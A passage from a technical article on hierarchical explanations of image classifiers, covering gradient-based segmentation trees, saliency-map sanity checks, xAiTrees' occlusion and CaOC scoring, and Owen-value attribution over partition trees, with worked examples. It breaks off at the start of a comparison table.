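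Singh and colleagues also tested the trees with adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to a picture that make the network give a wrong answer. They compared the order in which the pixels of MNIST digits joined the tree before and after these changes. The correlation was between 0.59 and 0.76 for five kinds of attack, compared with 0.13 to 0.26 when they built the tree from occlusion scores. They take this as evidence that ACD captures fundamental features of the image. But a tree that followed the strokes of the digit and ignored the network would also be stable, because the attacks leave most of the strokes in place. Testing whether a tree is model-centric requires changing the model while using the same picture.

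### From a gradient map to a tree

The xAiTrees framework, whose journal version is *Explaining with Trees* (Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman, 2026), uses existing maps of pixel scores. It can start from any of four:

- Saliency is the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, $\partial z_c / \partial x_i$.
- Input × Gradient multiplies this gradient by the pixel's value, giving $x_i\, \partial z_c / \partial x_i$.
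- Integrated Gradients is the averaged-gradient map described earlier.
- Guided Backpropagation changes how the gradient travels backward through the network. At each ReLU it passes a value on only if the unit was active and the value is positive.

The remaining steps are the same for each map. The algorithm links every pixel to its neighbours and sets each link's weight to the difference between the two pixels' scores. A Binary Partition Tree or a hierarchical watershed then merges across the links with the smallest weights first. For human-centric trees, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues replace the gradient map with the output of Structured Edge Detection, which finds contours in the picture. In both cases, they score the finished regions by masking.

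The six-pixel image from the first section has grey values of 20, 24 and 200 in its top row and 31, 90 and 210 in its bottom row. Suppose the classifier responds mainly to pixels 4 and 5, the adjacent dark and mid-grey pixels in the bottom row. A gradient map might give scores of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.04 in the top row and 0.80, 0.85 and 0.01 in the bottom row. The table compares the merges in the two trees, using the difference between region averages.

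| Step | Tree from grey values | Tree from the gradient map | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 0.02 |
| 2 | {1, 2} and 4 | 3 and 6 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 0.05 |
| 4 | {1, 2, 4} and 5 | {1, 2} and {3, 6} | 0.085 |
| 5 | {1, 2, 4, 5} and {3, 6} | {1, 2, 3, 6} and {4, 5} | 0.7575 |

Pixels 4 and 5 now form a region that someone can mask and score by itself. In the tree built from grey values, the smallest region that contains both is the four-pixel dark area. The drawback is that step 4 joins the darkest pixels in the image to the brightest, because the classifier ignores them all. A person might have trouble naming that region.

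The gradient tree also has a weakness that ACD was designed to avoid. It merges pixels with similar scores, whether or not the network uses them together. Two neighbouring pixels may have equal scores for unrelated reasons, and two pixels that matter only in combination may have unequal scores and end up in separate branches.

### Sanity checks on gradient maps

Such a tree can reflect the model only if the map does, and there is good reason to doubt some maps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared explanations of trained networks with explanations of the same networks after erasing what the networks had learned. A map that stays the same after this can't show what the network learned.

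In the main version of the test, they replaced the weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and continuing layer by layer toward the input. After each step, they compared the new map with the original. They used Inception v3 on ImageNet and smaller networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures.

Ordinary gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially, so they passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Randomising one layer at a time gave similar results.

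Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient were in between. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, the shape of the bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of the network. The ranking of pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, also stayed similar. But when they included the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

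In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new pictures. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The Integrated Gradients map also showed the digit clearly, and an analyst could easily have mistaken the map for a legitimate explanation.

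They also ran an edge detector, which uses no classifier, on the photographs. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the explanations, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants.

A simple network shows how edges can get into a gradient map. It slides one 3-by-3 filter $w$ over a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Let $a$ be 1 where a unit is active and 0 where it is not. For a pixel away from the border of the image, the gradient is

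$$\frac{\partial\,\text{output}}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

so it depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. In a plain patch of sky the filter gives the same response everywhere, the units are all active or all inactive, and every pixel receives the same gradient. Where the sky meets a roof, some units are active and others aren't, so the gradient changes. The outline of the roof appears in the map even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they did not prove it.

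### The debate since 2018

The result for Guided Backpropagation has held up well. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical review of explanation methods, notes that it is an empirical finding and not a theorem, but still counts it among the strongest criticisms of the method. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) instead emphasises that the numerical comparisons sometimes disagreed with the visual impression. A similarity score can indicate a large change between two maps that look nearly the same to a person.

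Passing the test is also only a minimum. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats it as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. A map can change completely when the weights change and still explain both networks wrongly.

The more serious objection is that a method can fail the randomization test even when its maps are correct. A 2023 critique, cited in *Playing the network backward* (2026), found that the maps can stay deceptively similar because some of the picture's structure and the relative strength of the activations survive when the upper layers are randomized. A correct map of the damaged network would then still resemble the original map. Adebayo and colleagues accept part of this. They note that a network that starts with random weights and trains on a single picture can perform tasks such as removing noise, which suggests that the architecture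 itself matters. A map that doesn't depend on the learned weights may therefore still contain information about the architecture, but that wouldn't make it useful for finding a bias, which a network acquires from its training data.

Researchers still use the test, but some rely on it less. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it to VGG16 as one diagnostic among others and acknowledges the shortcomings of randomising from the top down. *Playing the network backward* repeats the layer-by-layer version on 565 ImageNet pictures. It also tests LIME and KernelSHAP, which both mask superpixels. The output of a fully randomised ResNet-50 no longer depended on the superpixels, so both methods produced flat maps, and the paper sets their similarity to zero by convention. Methods that mask regions therefore have an advantage in this test, because their scores come from the network's output.

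An explanation map can look like the output of an edge detector and still depend on what the network learned. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents a method that looks for pixels sufficient to preserve a network's output. Its maps can resemble an edge detector's, but they changed substantially when the researchers randomised all the network's weights. Across 100 ImageNet pictures, the average correlation between the original and recalculated maps was only 0.278. After thresholding, the overlap between the highlighted areas of the two maps was about 4% of their combined area.

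The results also vary with the network and with the layer. In 2018, SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of a picture, changed substantially when Adebayo and colleagues trained on shuffled labels. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, found a mixed result when its authors randomised the weights and tested 40 pictures from four apple classes:

| Layers randomised, from the output down | Grad-CAM: correlation with original map | SmoothGrad: correlation with original map |
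|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.392 | 0.746 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.365 | 0.808 |
| Also the next four blocks | 0.291 | 0.321 |
| The whole network | 0.177 | 0.256 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that low-level image structure determines much of the SmoothGrad map, independently of what the classifier learned. The table only partly supports this. If image structure alone were responsible, the correlation should have stayed high after the middle blocks became random, but it fell to 0.321. The map more likely depended on features in the middle of the network, and hardly at all on how the final layer turned them into a diagnosis. Such a map could show that the network had learned to recognise a pattern without showing that it used the pattern to predict this class.

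### When a gradient tree is partly an edge tree

A tree built from a map has boundaries where the scores change. If the scores change in the same places for a trained and a random network, the boundaries come from the picture and the architecture. This is clearest for Guided Backpropagation, whose trees probably follow many of the same contours as a human-centric tree, although the merge order may differ because the two maps weight the same contour differently.

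With Input × Gradient, the picture itself affects the tree, as a small calculation shows. If the gradient is 0.01 at all six pixels, the scores are the grey values divided by 100, and the tree is identical to the tree from grey values. If the gradient keeps its size but alternates in sign like a checkerboard, as a crude imitation of random weights, the scores become 0.20, −0.24 and 2.00 in the top row and −0.31, 0.90 and −2.10 in the bottom row. Pixels 1 and 2 still merge first, followed by pixel 4 and then pixel 5. Only the bright column is split, with pixel 3 joining next and pixel 6 last. Four of the five merged regions are the same as in the tree from grey values.

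Dark pixels have small values, so their scores stay close to zero and to one another almost regardless of the gradient. Integrated Gradients with a black starting image also multiplies by the pixel values and has the same problem. If the tree uses signed scores, bright regions are more likely to break up when the signs become random. A tree built from absolute values would lose the signs, which changed most in the 2018 tests.

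Saliency avoids this multiplication and, by the 2018 results, is the safest of the four maps. A plain patch of sky may still merge early because its pixels have similar gradients, as it would in a tree built from edges. Some overlap is expected even when everything works properly, because the early filters of a trained network respond to edges. A network that recognises fences by their diamond pattern should produce boundaries along the wires. The overlap becomes a problem when someone treats the tree as independent evidence of what the network learned.

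xAiTrees scores regions by masking them and using the network's output, so a tree that mostly follows edges can still lead to a useful explanation, much as an ordinary human-centric tree can. But such a tree can't support the claim that the network chose the regions. This matters because Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues got their highest performance in masking tests with trees from Guided Backpropagation, the map that changed least under randomisation. A useful control would be to build the same kind of tree from a randomised copy of the network and score the tree's regions with the trained network. If the results were just as good, the advantage would have to come from something other than the learned weights used to make the map.

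## xAiTrees: scoring every region in either kind of tree

xAiTrees applies the same scoring, selection and display steps to human-centric and model-centric trees, so when two trees for the same picture give different explanations, the cause is the way they group the pixels.

The abstract of the 2024 preprint refers to the model's "reasoning", while the journal version by Rodrigues and colleagues mostly uses "decision-making". The newer term is safer because hiding parts of a picture measures how the output depends on the input, not how the network computes it. The steps, settings and examples below come from the preprint.

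xAiTrees builds a segmentation tree, hides each region in turn to score it, and selects the regions whose scores stand out from those of nearby nodes in the tree. It then adds up scores from large regions to small ones and displays the regions above a threshold.

### Building the tree

The same team had already worked with each kind of grouping separately. Rodrigues, in *Publications*, describes a method that reduces the noise in gradient maps by emphasising the regions that separate one class from another. A face verification project instead used facial regions that people can name, according to *Caroline Mazini-Rodrigues*, a research page at EPITA, a French engineering school.

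In xAiTrees the user chooses between these approaches by choosing a map. An edge map gives a human-centric tree, and any of the four gradient maps described earlier gives a model-centric one. The user also chooses how to merge the regions: with a Binary Partition Tree, a watershed ordered by area or a watershed ordered by volume. The names of the main versions reflect these choices:

| Name | Map | Type of tree |
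|---|---|---|
| Tree | Edges | Watershed by area |
| IG-Tree | Integrated Gradients | Watershed by area |
| TreeB | Edges | Binary Partition Tree |
| BP-TreeB | Guided Backpropagation | Binary Partition Tree |

A suffix gives the score. Tree-Occ uses ordinary occlusion, for example, and Tree-CaOC uses the ranking score explained below.

The last choice is the minimum size of a region. For photographs of cats and dogs, the researchers tried 200, 300, 400 and 500 pixels. For CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels, they tried 4, 16, 32 and 64.

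The minimum region size keeps the number of network runs practical. If the filter keeps only merges between two regions of at least 500 pixels each, a 224 by 224 pixel picture can have at most 100 smallest regions, and its Binary Partition Tree can have at most 199 nodes instead of 100,351. With a minimum of 200 pixels, the limits are 250 regions and 499 nodes. Both settings require far fewer runs than LIME, which uses 1,000 masked pictures by default.

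With a larger minimum size, small cues lose their own node. The 484-pixel logo from the earlier example can be a separate region with a minimum of 400 pixels but not with 500. The effect also depends on the type of tree. Using Integrated Gradients and the network VGG-16, the researchers measured how often hiding the selected regions changed the predicted class. Raising the minimum from 200 to 500 pixels reduced this rate from 33% to 12% for the Binary Partition Tree, while the rate for the watershed by area went from 42% to 43%. This is probably because Integrated Gradients scatters high scores over isolated pixels. A Binary Partition Tree doesn't merge these pixels until late, so it forms few medium-sized regions, while a watershed ordered by area absorbs these pixels early.

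### Scoring a region by occlusion

The simpler of the two scores is the occlusion score from the first section. It is still the absolute change in the class output, but the occluded regions are nodes of a tree instead of sliding squares.

xAiTrees scores every node separately, from the whole image down to the smallest regions. Unlike DSEG-LIME, it therefore also scores cues inside large, low-scoring regions, although later steps can still hide these cues.

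The scores of a region's parts don't have to add up to the score of the whole region. Opposite effects inside a region can cancel out, as they can in DSEG-LIME, and the effect of hiding one part can depend on whether another is hidden. For example, a classifier may need only one eye to recognise a dog, so hiding either eye alone does little, but hiding both does a lot.

### CaOC: comparing a picture with other pictures

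A change of 0.4 in a class score is hard to interpret by itself, because it may be the difference between a typical example and a poor one for one class but negligible for another. So CaOC measures the change against the scores of other pictures.

The calculation starts with a set of pictures, including the one to explain. The algorithm sorts them by their output for class $c$, from highest to lowest. It then hides region $R$ in the picture of interest, sorts the set again and counts how many places the picture has moved:

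$$\mathrm{CaOC}_c(R) = \left| \mathrm{pos}(Seq_c, x) - \mathrm{pos}(Seq'_c, x) \right|$$

where $x$ is the picture of interest, $Seq_c$ is the order before hiding the region and $Seq'_c$ the order afterwards.

Suppose six photographs have "dog" scores of 9.0, 8.0, 7.9, 7.8, 7.7 and 3.0. In the second photograph, hiding an ear lowers the score from 8.0 to 7.6. The photograph drops from second place to fifth, so the ear's CaOC is 3. In the first photograph, hiding an ear lowers the score from 9.0 to 8.6, but the photograph stays in first place, so the ear's CaOC is 0. Ordinary occlusion would give both ears a score of 0.4.

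The researchers call the score "globally aware" because it takes into account how the network responds to a range of images, even when explaining only one. This is useful for finding dataset bias. If the network gives most of the "dog" photographs similar scores, and hiding the cage bars in one moves it to the bottom of the ranking, that photograph needed the bars to score as high as the others.

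CaOC comes from Ms-IV (Multiscale Interpretable Visualization), which the same team published in 2024 in *Information Sciences* together with a second method, MAGE (Maximum Activation Groups Extraction). MAGE looks for combinations of a network's features that together have a meaning across the dataset, and groups similar patterns into "concepts". Ms-IV then shows where in a picture such a concept matters. A score that compares pictures suits this purpose because a concept belongs to the whole network, not to one picture. EPITA gives the score's full name as Class-aware Order Correlation, but the formula in xAiTrees only follows the position of a single picture and involves no correlation coefficient.

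The extra computation is small. Hiding a region in one photograph doesn't affect the scores of the others, so the network has to process each of those only once.

The ranking loses information about how much the score changed. In the example, a region that lowered the second photograph's score from 8.0 to 3.5 would have a CaOC of 3, the same as the ear, because 3.5 is still above the last photograph's 3.0. Hiding that region would change the output more than ten times as much as hiding the ear. With a small set of pictures, many regions will tie or have a CaOC of zero. The result also depends on which pictures are in the set. If the set had twenty more photographs with scores between 3.5 and 7.6, the two regions' CaOC values would differ by twenty.

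In the masking tests, ordinary occlusion seemed to explain individual images better, but volunteers looking for planted biases did best with CaOC on a tree built from edges.

### Selecting regions by persistence

A tree with several hundred scored regions is too much for anyone to read, but showing only the highest-scoring regions would include many near-duplicates. If cage bars score 0.8, the bars with a thin strip of wall score 0.75, and a dog's head scores 0.7, the top two regions would both show the bars and leave out the head.

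xAiTrees looks for peaks instead. It treats each node of the tree as a place with a height equal to its score, and each node's neighbours are its parent and its children. A node is a peak, or local maximum, if its score is higher than those of all its neighbours. The bars with the strip of wall are next to the bars in the tree and have a lower score, so they aren't a peak. The technique of building a second structure on the nodes of a segmentation tree has the name shaping in image processing.

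Not every peak is worth showing, because small random differences between scores also create peaks. Persistence measures how far a peak stands out before it merges with a higher one. Take a photograph of a dog in front of a cage, with these scores:

- The whole image has a score of 0.5 and two children, the dog and the background.
- The dog has a score of 0.3, its head 0.7 and its body 0.2.
- The background has a score of 0.6, the cage bars 0.8 and the wall 0.1.

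Imagine that water covers all the nodes and slowly drains away. Nodes appear above the surface in order of their scores, and neighbouring nodes join into islands:

| Water level | Node that appears | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Bars | The first island forms |
| 0.7 | Head | A separate island forms |
| 0.6 | Background | It joins the bars |
| 0.5 | Whole image | It joins the island with the bars |
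| 0.3 | Dog | It connects the head to the island with the bars |
| 0.2 | Body | It joins the island |
| 0.1 | Wall | It joins the island, and every node is now above the water |

When two islands meet, the one with the lower peak ends. The head's island therefore lasts from 0.7 to 0.3, a persistence of 0.4. The bars have the highest peak, so their island lasts from 0.8 until the last node appears at 0.1, a persistence of 0.7. Selecting regions with a persistence of at least 0.3 keeps both, while raising the minimum to 0.5 keeps only the bars.

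The head's persistence also depends on the scores of the larger regions around it. Suppose hiding the whole dog changed the output by 0.65 instead of 0.3. The dog would then join the head early, and the head's island would meet the bars at 0.5, when the whole image appears. The head's persistence would fall to 0.2, although hiding the head would have the same effect as before. Persistence favours a region that matters much more than the larger regions around it. This helps find a small cue on an unimportant background, but the head of an important dog may be left out.

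With ordinary occlusion, persistence is a difference between class scores, while with CaOC it is a number of places in a ranking, so each score needs its own cut-off.

### Adding importance from coarse to fine

Before displaying the result, xAiTrees adds to each region's importance score the scores of the larger regions that contain it, so that the total reflects the region's context. The developers' example is a picture of a dog with its owner. Suppose the class is "dog", and hiding either the dog's ear or the owner's hand changes the output by 0.2, so the two regions start with equal scores. If hiding the whole dog changes the output by 3 and hiding the whole owner changes it by 0.3, the ear is part of something the classifier depends on, while the hand is not. After the addition, the ear has a score of 3.2 and the hand 0.5, not counting the score of the whole image, which is the same for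 both.

Adding up the scores also helps when cues can replace each other. For example, a classifier may respond to cage bars on either side of a dog. Hiding one side changes the output by only 0.05, but hiding both changes it by 0.8. If some node contains both sets of bars, its 0.8 is added to the score of each side, so both can still rank high in the final picture. A method that scored only the small regions would miss both sides.

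The 2024 preprint doesn't make clear which tree the addition follows. It could be the segmentation tree, where each region inherits from the larger regions that contain it. It could also be the second tree, which records how the islands join as the water level falls. In the cage example, the root of that second tree is the wall, the last node to appear. The path continues through the body to the dog and divides there. One branch goes to the head, and the other goes through the whole image and the background to the bars. The totals are quite different:

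| Region | Own score | Total in the segmentation tree | Total in the second tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Head | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Background | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Whole image | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Dog | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Body | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Wall | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

The bars rank highest with either tree. If the display keeps only regions with at least 75% of the highest total, the head stays visible with the segmentation tree, where it has 79% of the bars' total, but disappears with the second tree, where it has 52%. The segmentation tree fits the dog-and-owner argument much better, because in the second tree the bars inherit importance from the dog and its body, neither of which contains the bars. Rodrigues links to the public code, where a user can check which sum the software calculates.

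The segmentation tree causes a different problem. Scores are never negative, so a region's total is never lower than that of the region containing it. The wall scores only 0.1, but with the inherited 1.1 it ranks above the entire background and the entire dog. If the software displays only selected regions, selection by persistence would exclude the wall because it isn't a peak. Even among selected regions, adding inherited scores favours those deep in the tree.

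Inherited importance can also obscure a small cue inside an unimportant parent. Suppose a "dog" classifier has learned to rely on a photographer's logo. In one image, the background contains the logo, which raises the output by 0.7, and a cat toy, which lowers it by 0.6. Hiding the whole background removes both, so the output changes by only 0.1. Hiding the dog's head changes the output by 0.9, hiding the whole dog by 0.8, and hiding the whole image by 0.9.

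| Region | Own score | Scores inherited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.9 | 0.8 + 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Logo | 0.7 | 0.1 + 0.9 | 1.7 |

The logo's own score is 78% of the head's, which would pass a threshold of 75%, but its total is only 65% of the head's, so it disappears from the display. It would still easily pass the selection step, because its score is far above the background's 0.1, giving it a persistence of 0.6. The weak parent raises the logo's persistence but adds little to its total. Someone looking for dataset bias should therefore check the selected regions' own scores as well as their totals.

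### A cat classified as a dishwasher

The final display shows only the regions whose importance reaches a chosen threshold. A low threshold leaves large parts of the picture visible. Raising it step by step leaves fewer and usually smaller regions, so a user can read the explanation from coarse to fine.

The researchers did this for pictures of cats and dogs that VGG-16 or ResNet18, both trained on ImageNet, had misclassified. In one case the network had labelled a cat as a dishwasher. They used Tree-Occ with a minimum region size of 500 pixels. At the first levels the explanation highlighted the sink and left out the cat. At the most selective level only the cat's dish remained.

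The sink suggests that the network relied on the kitchen around the cat. The dish is a more specific possible cause of the mistake, since photographs of dishwashers often contain dishes. A Grad-CAM map might have covered both regions with a single blob.

The researchers write that the model "seems to focus" on the dish after the sink. But the network processes the whole picture in one pass, so the order comes from the threshold. Adding the scores may also cause some of the narrowing. If the dish lies inside the sink's region, its total cannot be lower than the sink's, whatever effect the dish has by itself. The dish also scores higher than other parts of the sink, which is better evidence because all of those parts inherit the same amount. To test the suspicion directly, one could cover only the dish and see whether "dishwasher" is still the top class, then do the same with the rest of the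 sink.

In another picture, the network labelled a pet as a fence, and Tree-Occ highlighted the diamond pattern of the wire. This explanation is easy to interpret because the highlighted texture is one that a person can name.

A third picture, of a cat with the label "hamper", is harder to interpret. The hamper was the most important region, but the cat was also visible at the lower thresholds and disappeared at the higher one. The network may have taken the cat as weak evidence for a hamper, or the cat may have lowered the "hamper" score, in which case hiding it would have made the network more confident in the wrong label. The occlusion score can't distinguish these cases because it uses the absolute value of the change. Keeping the sign would distinguish them without extra computation.

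These pictures also included LIME explanations, which the researchers say could highlight interesting regions too. They judged that Tree-Occ showed the cause of the errors better, but this was their own reading of a few examples.

### Computing time and free settings

The time needed to build a tree varies with the image size and the minimum region size. A smaller minimum also leaves more nodes to hide and therefore requires more runs of the network, so searching for small cues takes the most computation.

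They also acknowledge that choosing the display threshold takes experimentation. The threshold is only one of many settings. Five maps, three ways of building the tree, four minimum sizes and two scores give 120 versions for each network and dataset, not counting the choice of how much persistence a region needs. The researchers tested all 120 and presented a few in the main paper. They could compare the versions using planted biases and masking tests, but someone with a new classifier and an unknown fault doesn't know which one to trust.

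This freedom can mislead a user who expects a certain answer. In the cage example, a threshold of 75% of the highest total shows the bars and the dog's head, while a threshold of 90% shows only the bars. A user who believes the classifier recognises dogs could prefer the first picture because it contains part of a dog, or switch to another tree in which the bars don't form a region. It would be safer to choose the settings on pictures where the important region is known, then keep them unchanged for the pictures under investigation.

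## Dividing the prediction among regions with Owen values

xAiTrees hides one region at a time, which gives misleading scores when regions matter together, as a dog's two eyes may. If one visible eye is enough to raise the output for "dog" by 0.6, both eyes score zero. If the classifier needs both eyes, each scores 0.6, and the two scores add up to twice the real effect.

Another family of methods explains an output by dividing credit for it among the regions that jointly produce it, using a rule with stated guarantees. The best-known rule, the Shapley value, takes far too many runs of the network for an ordinary photograph. A segmentation tree makes a related rule, the Owen value, practical.

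### The Shapley value

Suppose a photograph has four regions: a dog's head (a), its body (b), cage bars (c) and a wall (d). The classifier's output for "dog" is 0 when the whole picture is masked. Showing the head adds 0.2, the body 0.1 and the bars 0.3. The wall adds nothing by itself, but showing the head, bars and wall together adds another 0.4, so the full picture scores 1.0.

Shapley values are calculated by uncovering the regions one at a time and crediting each with the rise in the output when it appears. The credit depends on the order, so a region's Shapley value is its average credit over all 24 orders. The extra 0.4 goes to whichever of the head, bars and wall appears last. Each of these three is the last to appear in a third of the orders, so it receives about 0.13 on top of its own contribution. The Shapley values are therefore 0.33 for the head, 0.10 for the body, 0.43 for the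 bars and 0.13 for the wall.

Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, give the general formula. If $N$ is the set of $n$ regions and $v(S)$ is the output when only the regions in $S$ are visible, the share of region $i$ is

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the regions in $S$ appear before $i$. With four regions it is 1/4 when $S$ is empty, 1/12 when $S$ has one or two members, and 1/4 when it has three. Rashid and colleagues write the same weight as

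$$\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, multiply by the binomial coefficient instead of dividing by it. With their weights, the body would receive 0.5 instead of 0.1, and the four shares would add up to 4.2. This is probably a typesetting error, because they also require the shares to add up to the output. The error makes no difference in a tree with two branches at every node, where the binomial coefficients all equal 1, but other trees require the version above.

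The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the difference between the output for the whole picture and the output for the masked one.
- Linearity: if one classifier's output is the sum of two others' outputs, each region's share is the sum of its shares for those two.
- Symmetry: two regions that make the same difference in every combination of other regions receive equal shares.
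- Dummy: a region that makes no difference in any combination receives zero.

Hiding the four regions one at a time does not satisfy efficiency. The losses are 0.6, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4, which add up to 1.8 because this method counts the extra 0.4 three times. Shapley values also keep their sign, unlike the scores in xAiTrees, so a cat that lowered the score for "hamper" would receive a negative share.

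The axioms guarantee a consistent division of the output, but they don't guarantee that the classifier gives sensible outputs for masked images. The values of $v$ depend on what replaces the masked regions. Teneggi and colleagues used the average of the training images, while Rashid and colleagues used uniform grey in their main test on photographs. A different fill can change every share without violating the axioms.

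The other problem is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs the output for every combination of regions, which means $2^n$ masked pictures for $n$ regions. Four regions need only 16 pictures, but treating each pixel of a 10 by 10 image as a region would take tens of trillions of years, even at a billion pictures per second.

### From groups to trees

Guillermo Owen published his rule in 1977 for players who already belong to groups. Applied to an image, it requires uncovering the regions of each group consecutively. When a region is uncovered, any combination of the other regions in its group may already be visible, but every other group is either fully visible or fully hidden.

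Suppose there are $m$ groups and the group of region $i$ has $t$ members. Let $H$ be a set of other groups, $Q_H$ all the regions in them, and $S$ a set of other members of $i$'s own group. The Owen value is

$$\Omega_i = \sum_{H}\sum_{S} \frac{1}{m\binom{m-1}{|H|}}\cdot\frac{1}{t\binom{t-1}{|S|}}\,\bigl[v(Q_H \cup S \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_H \cup S)\bigr]$$

With six regions in the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}, region 1 meets 8 combinations of the others instead of 32.

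A tree applies the same restriction at every level. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a widely used software package, computes values this way and calls them Owen values. A contributor on GitHub points out that the nested version is strictly the Winter value. Rashid and colleagues also call both versions Owen values.

Their method, ShapBPT, combines the rule with a Binary Partition Tree, and they derive a short formula for trees with two branches at every node. Let $T$ be a node with children $T_1$ and $T_2$, where $T_1$ contains $i$, and let $Q$ be the regions outside $T$ that are currently visible. Then

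$$\Omega_i(Q,T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q \cup T_2,\, T_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q,\, T_1)$$

At each split, the formula considers $T_1$ once with its sibling visible and once with its sibling hidden, and averages the results. When it reaches a node that it can't split, it divides that node's credit equally among the pixels:

$$\Omega_i(Q,T) = \frac{1}{|T|}\,\bigl[v(Q \cup T) - v(Q)\bigr]$$

In the example, a tree that follows objects puts the head and body in one branch and the bars and wall in the other. The head then appears in four situations: alone, with the body, with the whole background, and with everything else. It adds 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6, so its share is the average, 0.4. If the tree instead groups the head with the bars and the body with the wall, the head adds 0.6 only when everything else is visible and 0.2 in the other three situations, so its share falls to 0.3.

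| Region | Loss when hidden alone | Shapley value | Tree {a, b}, {c, d} | Tree {a, c}, {b, d} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head (a) | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Body (b) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bars (c) | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Wall (d) | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The classifier and the picture are the same for both trees, so the difference in credit comes only from the choice of tree. That choice could easily affect a search for dataset bias. In the object tree, the bars and the head each receive 0.4, and the dog and the background each receive half of the total. In the other tree, the bars receive 0.1 more than the head, and the background receives 0.6. The bars also have a higher Shapley value than the head. Each set of shares adds up to 1.0, so we can't use efficiency to choose between the trees.

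The body receives 0.1 every time because its contribution doesn't depend on the other regions. The tree affects the values only when regions interact. Similarly, Owen and Shapley values are identical for linear models, according to SHAP's documentation.

The third way to pair the regions pairs the head with the wall and the body with the bars. It gives 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. Each of the 24 orders fits exactly one of the three pairings, so averaging over the pairings gives the Shapley values. A photograph has far too many possible trees to average over them all, but comparing even two or three would show how much an explanation depends on the tree.

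A group's total is more stable than the shares inside it. In the object tree, the dog receives 0.5 no matter how the software divides it into parts, because the total depends only on showing or hiding the whole dog and the whole background. Someone who wants to know whether the background matters more than the dog can therefore stop at the first split.

### Why depth costs so much

Splitting a node takes two new runs of the network, one with each child visible. It also creates four new tasks, because the algorithm must examine each child with its sibling visible and with its sibling hidden. The number of runs for a balanced tree of depth $d$ is therefore

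$$A(d) = 4A(d-1) + 2 = \tfrac{2}{3}\,(4^d - 1)$$

which gives 2, 10, 42, 170 and 682 runs for depths 1 to 5, not counting the whole picture and the completely masked one. (The appendix by Rashid and colleagues prints the exponent as $d-1$, which contradicts their own recurrence but doesn't affect the rate of growth.)

SHAP's documentation describes the number of model runs as quadratic in the number of smallest regions. The two descriptions agree, because a balanced tree of depth $d$ has $2^d$ smallest regions, and the square of that number is $4^d$. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels still requires about 1.7 billion runs.

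The software therefore limits the number of runs. The default in SHAP's *_partition.py*, the source file for the method, is 500, which is enough to split a balanced tree completely to depth 4, giving only 16 regions. Following a single branch to isolate one region takes far fewer runs. At depth $d$ it takes $2^{d+1}-2$, or 254 at depth 7 and 510 at depth 8. In a balanced tree, a region at depth 7 covers about 390 of the photograph's pixels. A much smaller cue, such as an identification code on a scanned page, may never become a separate region within the default limit.

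A tree that follows objects helps if it reaches the relevant region in fewer splits. For example, an object might fill the middle four cells of a 4 by 4 picture. Splitting the picture into left and right halves cuts the object in two, and splitting each half into top and bottom leaves one cell of the object in each quarter. The algorithm then needs two more splits in every quarter to separate the object from its surroundings. This takes 106 runs, even if the algorithm skips every rectangle that contains no part of the object. A tree with the object and the background as its two main branches needs two runs.

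The equal division among pixels also works better with such a tree. When the budget runs out, each unsplit region's credit goes to all its pixels equally. This does little harm if the region is a patch of fur, but if it contains half an ear and a piece of wall, the wall receives credit that belongs to the ear.

Rashid and colleagues tested the idea with an artificial classifier whose output was the proportion of the object's pixels still visible. They varied the budget from 100 to 2,000 runs, and rectangles needed a much larger budget than Binary Partition Trees to reach similar results. This supports the idea for classifiers that rely on whole objects. But if a classifier relies on the lower edge of a car together with the road beneath it, a tree that separates the car from the road may need more splits than one made of rectangles.

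### Four systems and their trees

Four systems use this approach or something close to it. They differ mainly in where the tree comes from.

| System | How it divides the picture | Classifier used to build the tree | Which parts it explores |
|---|---|---|---|
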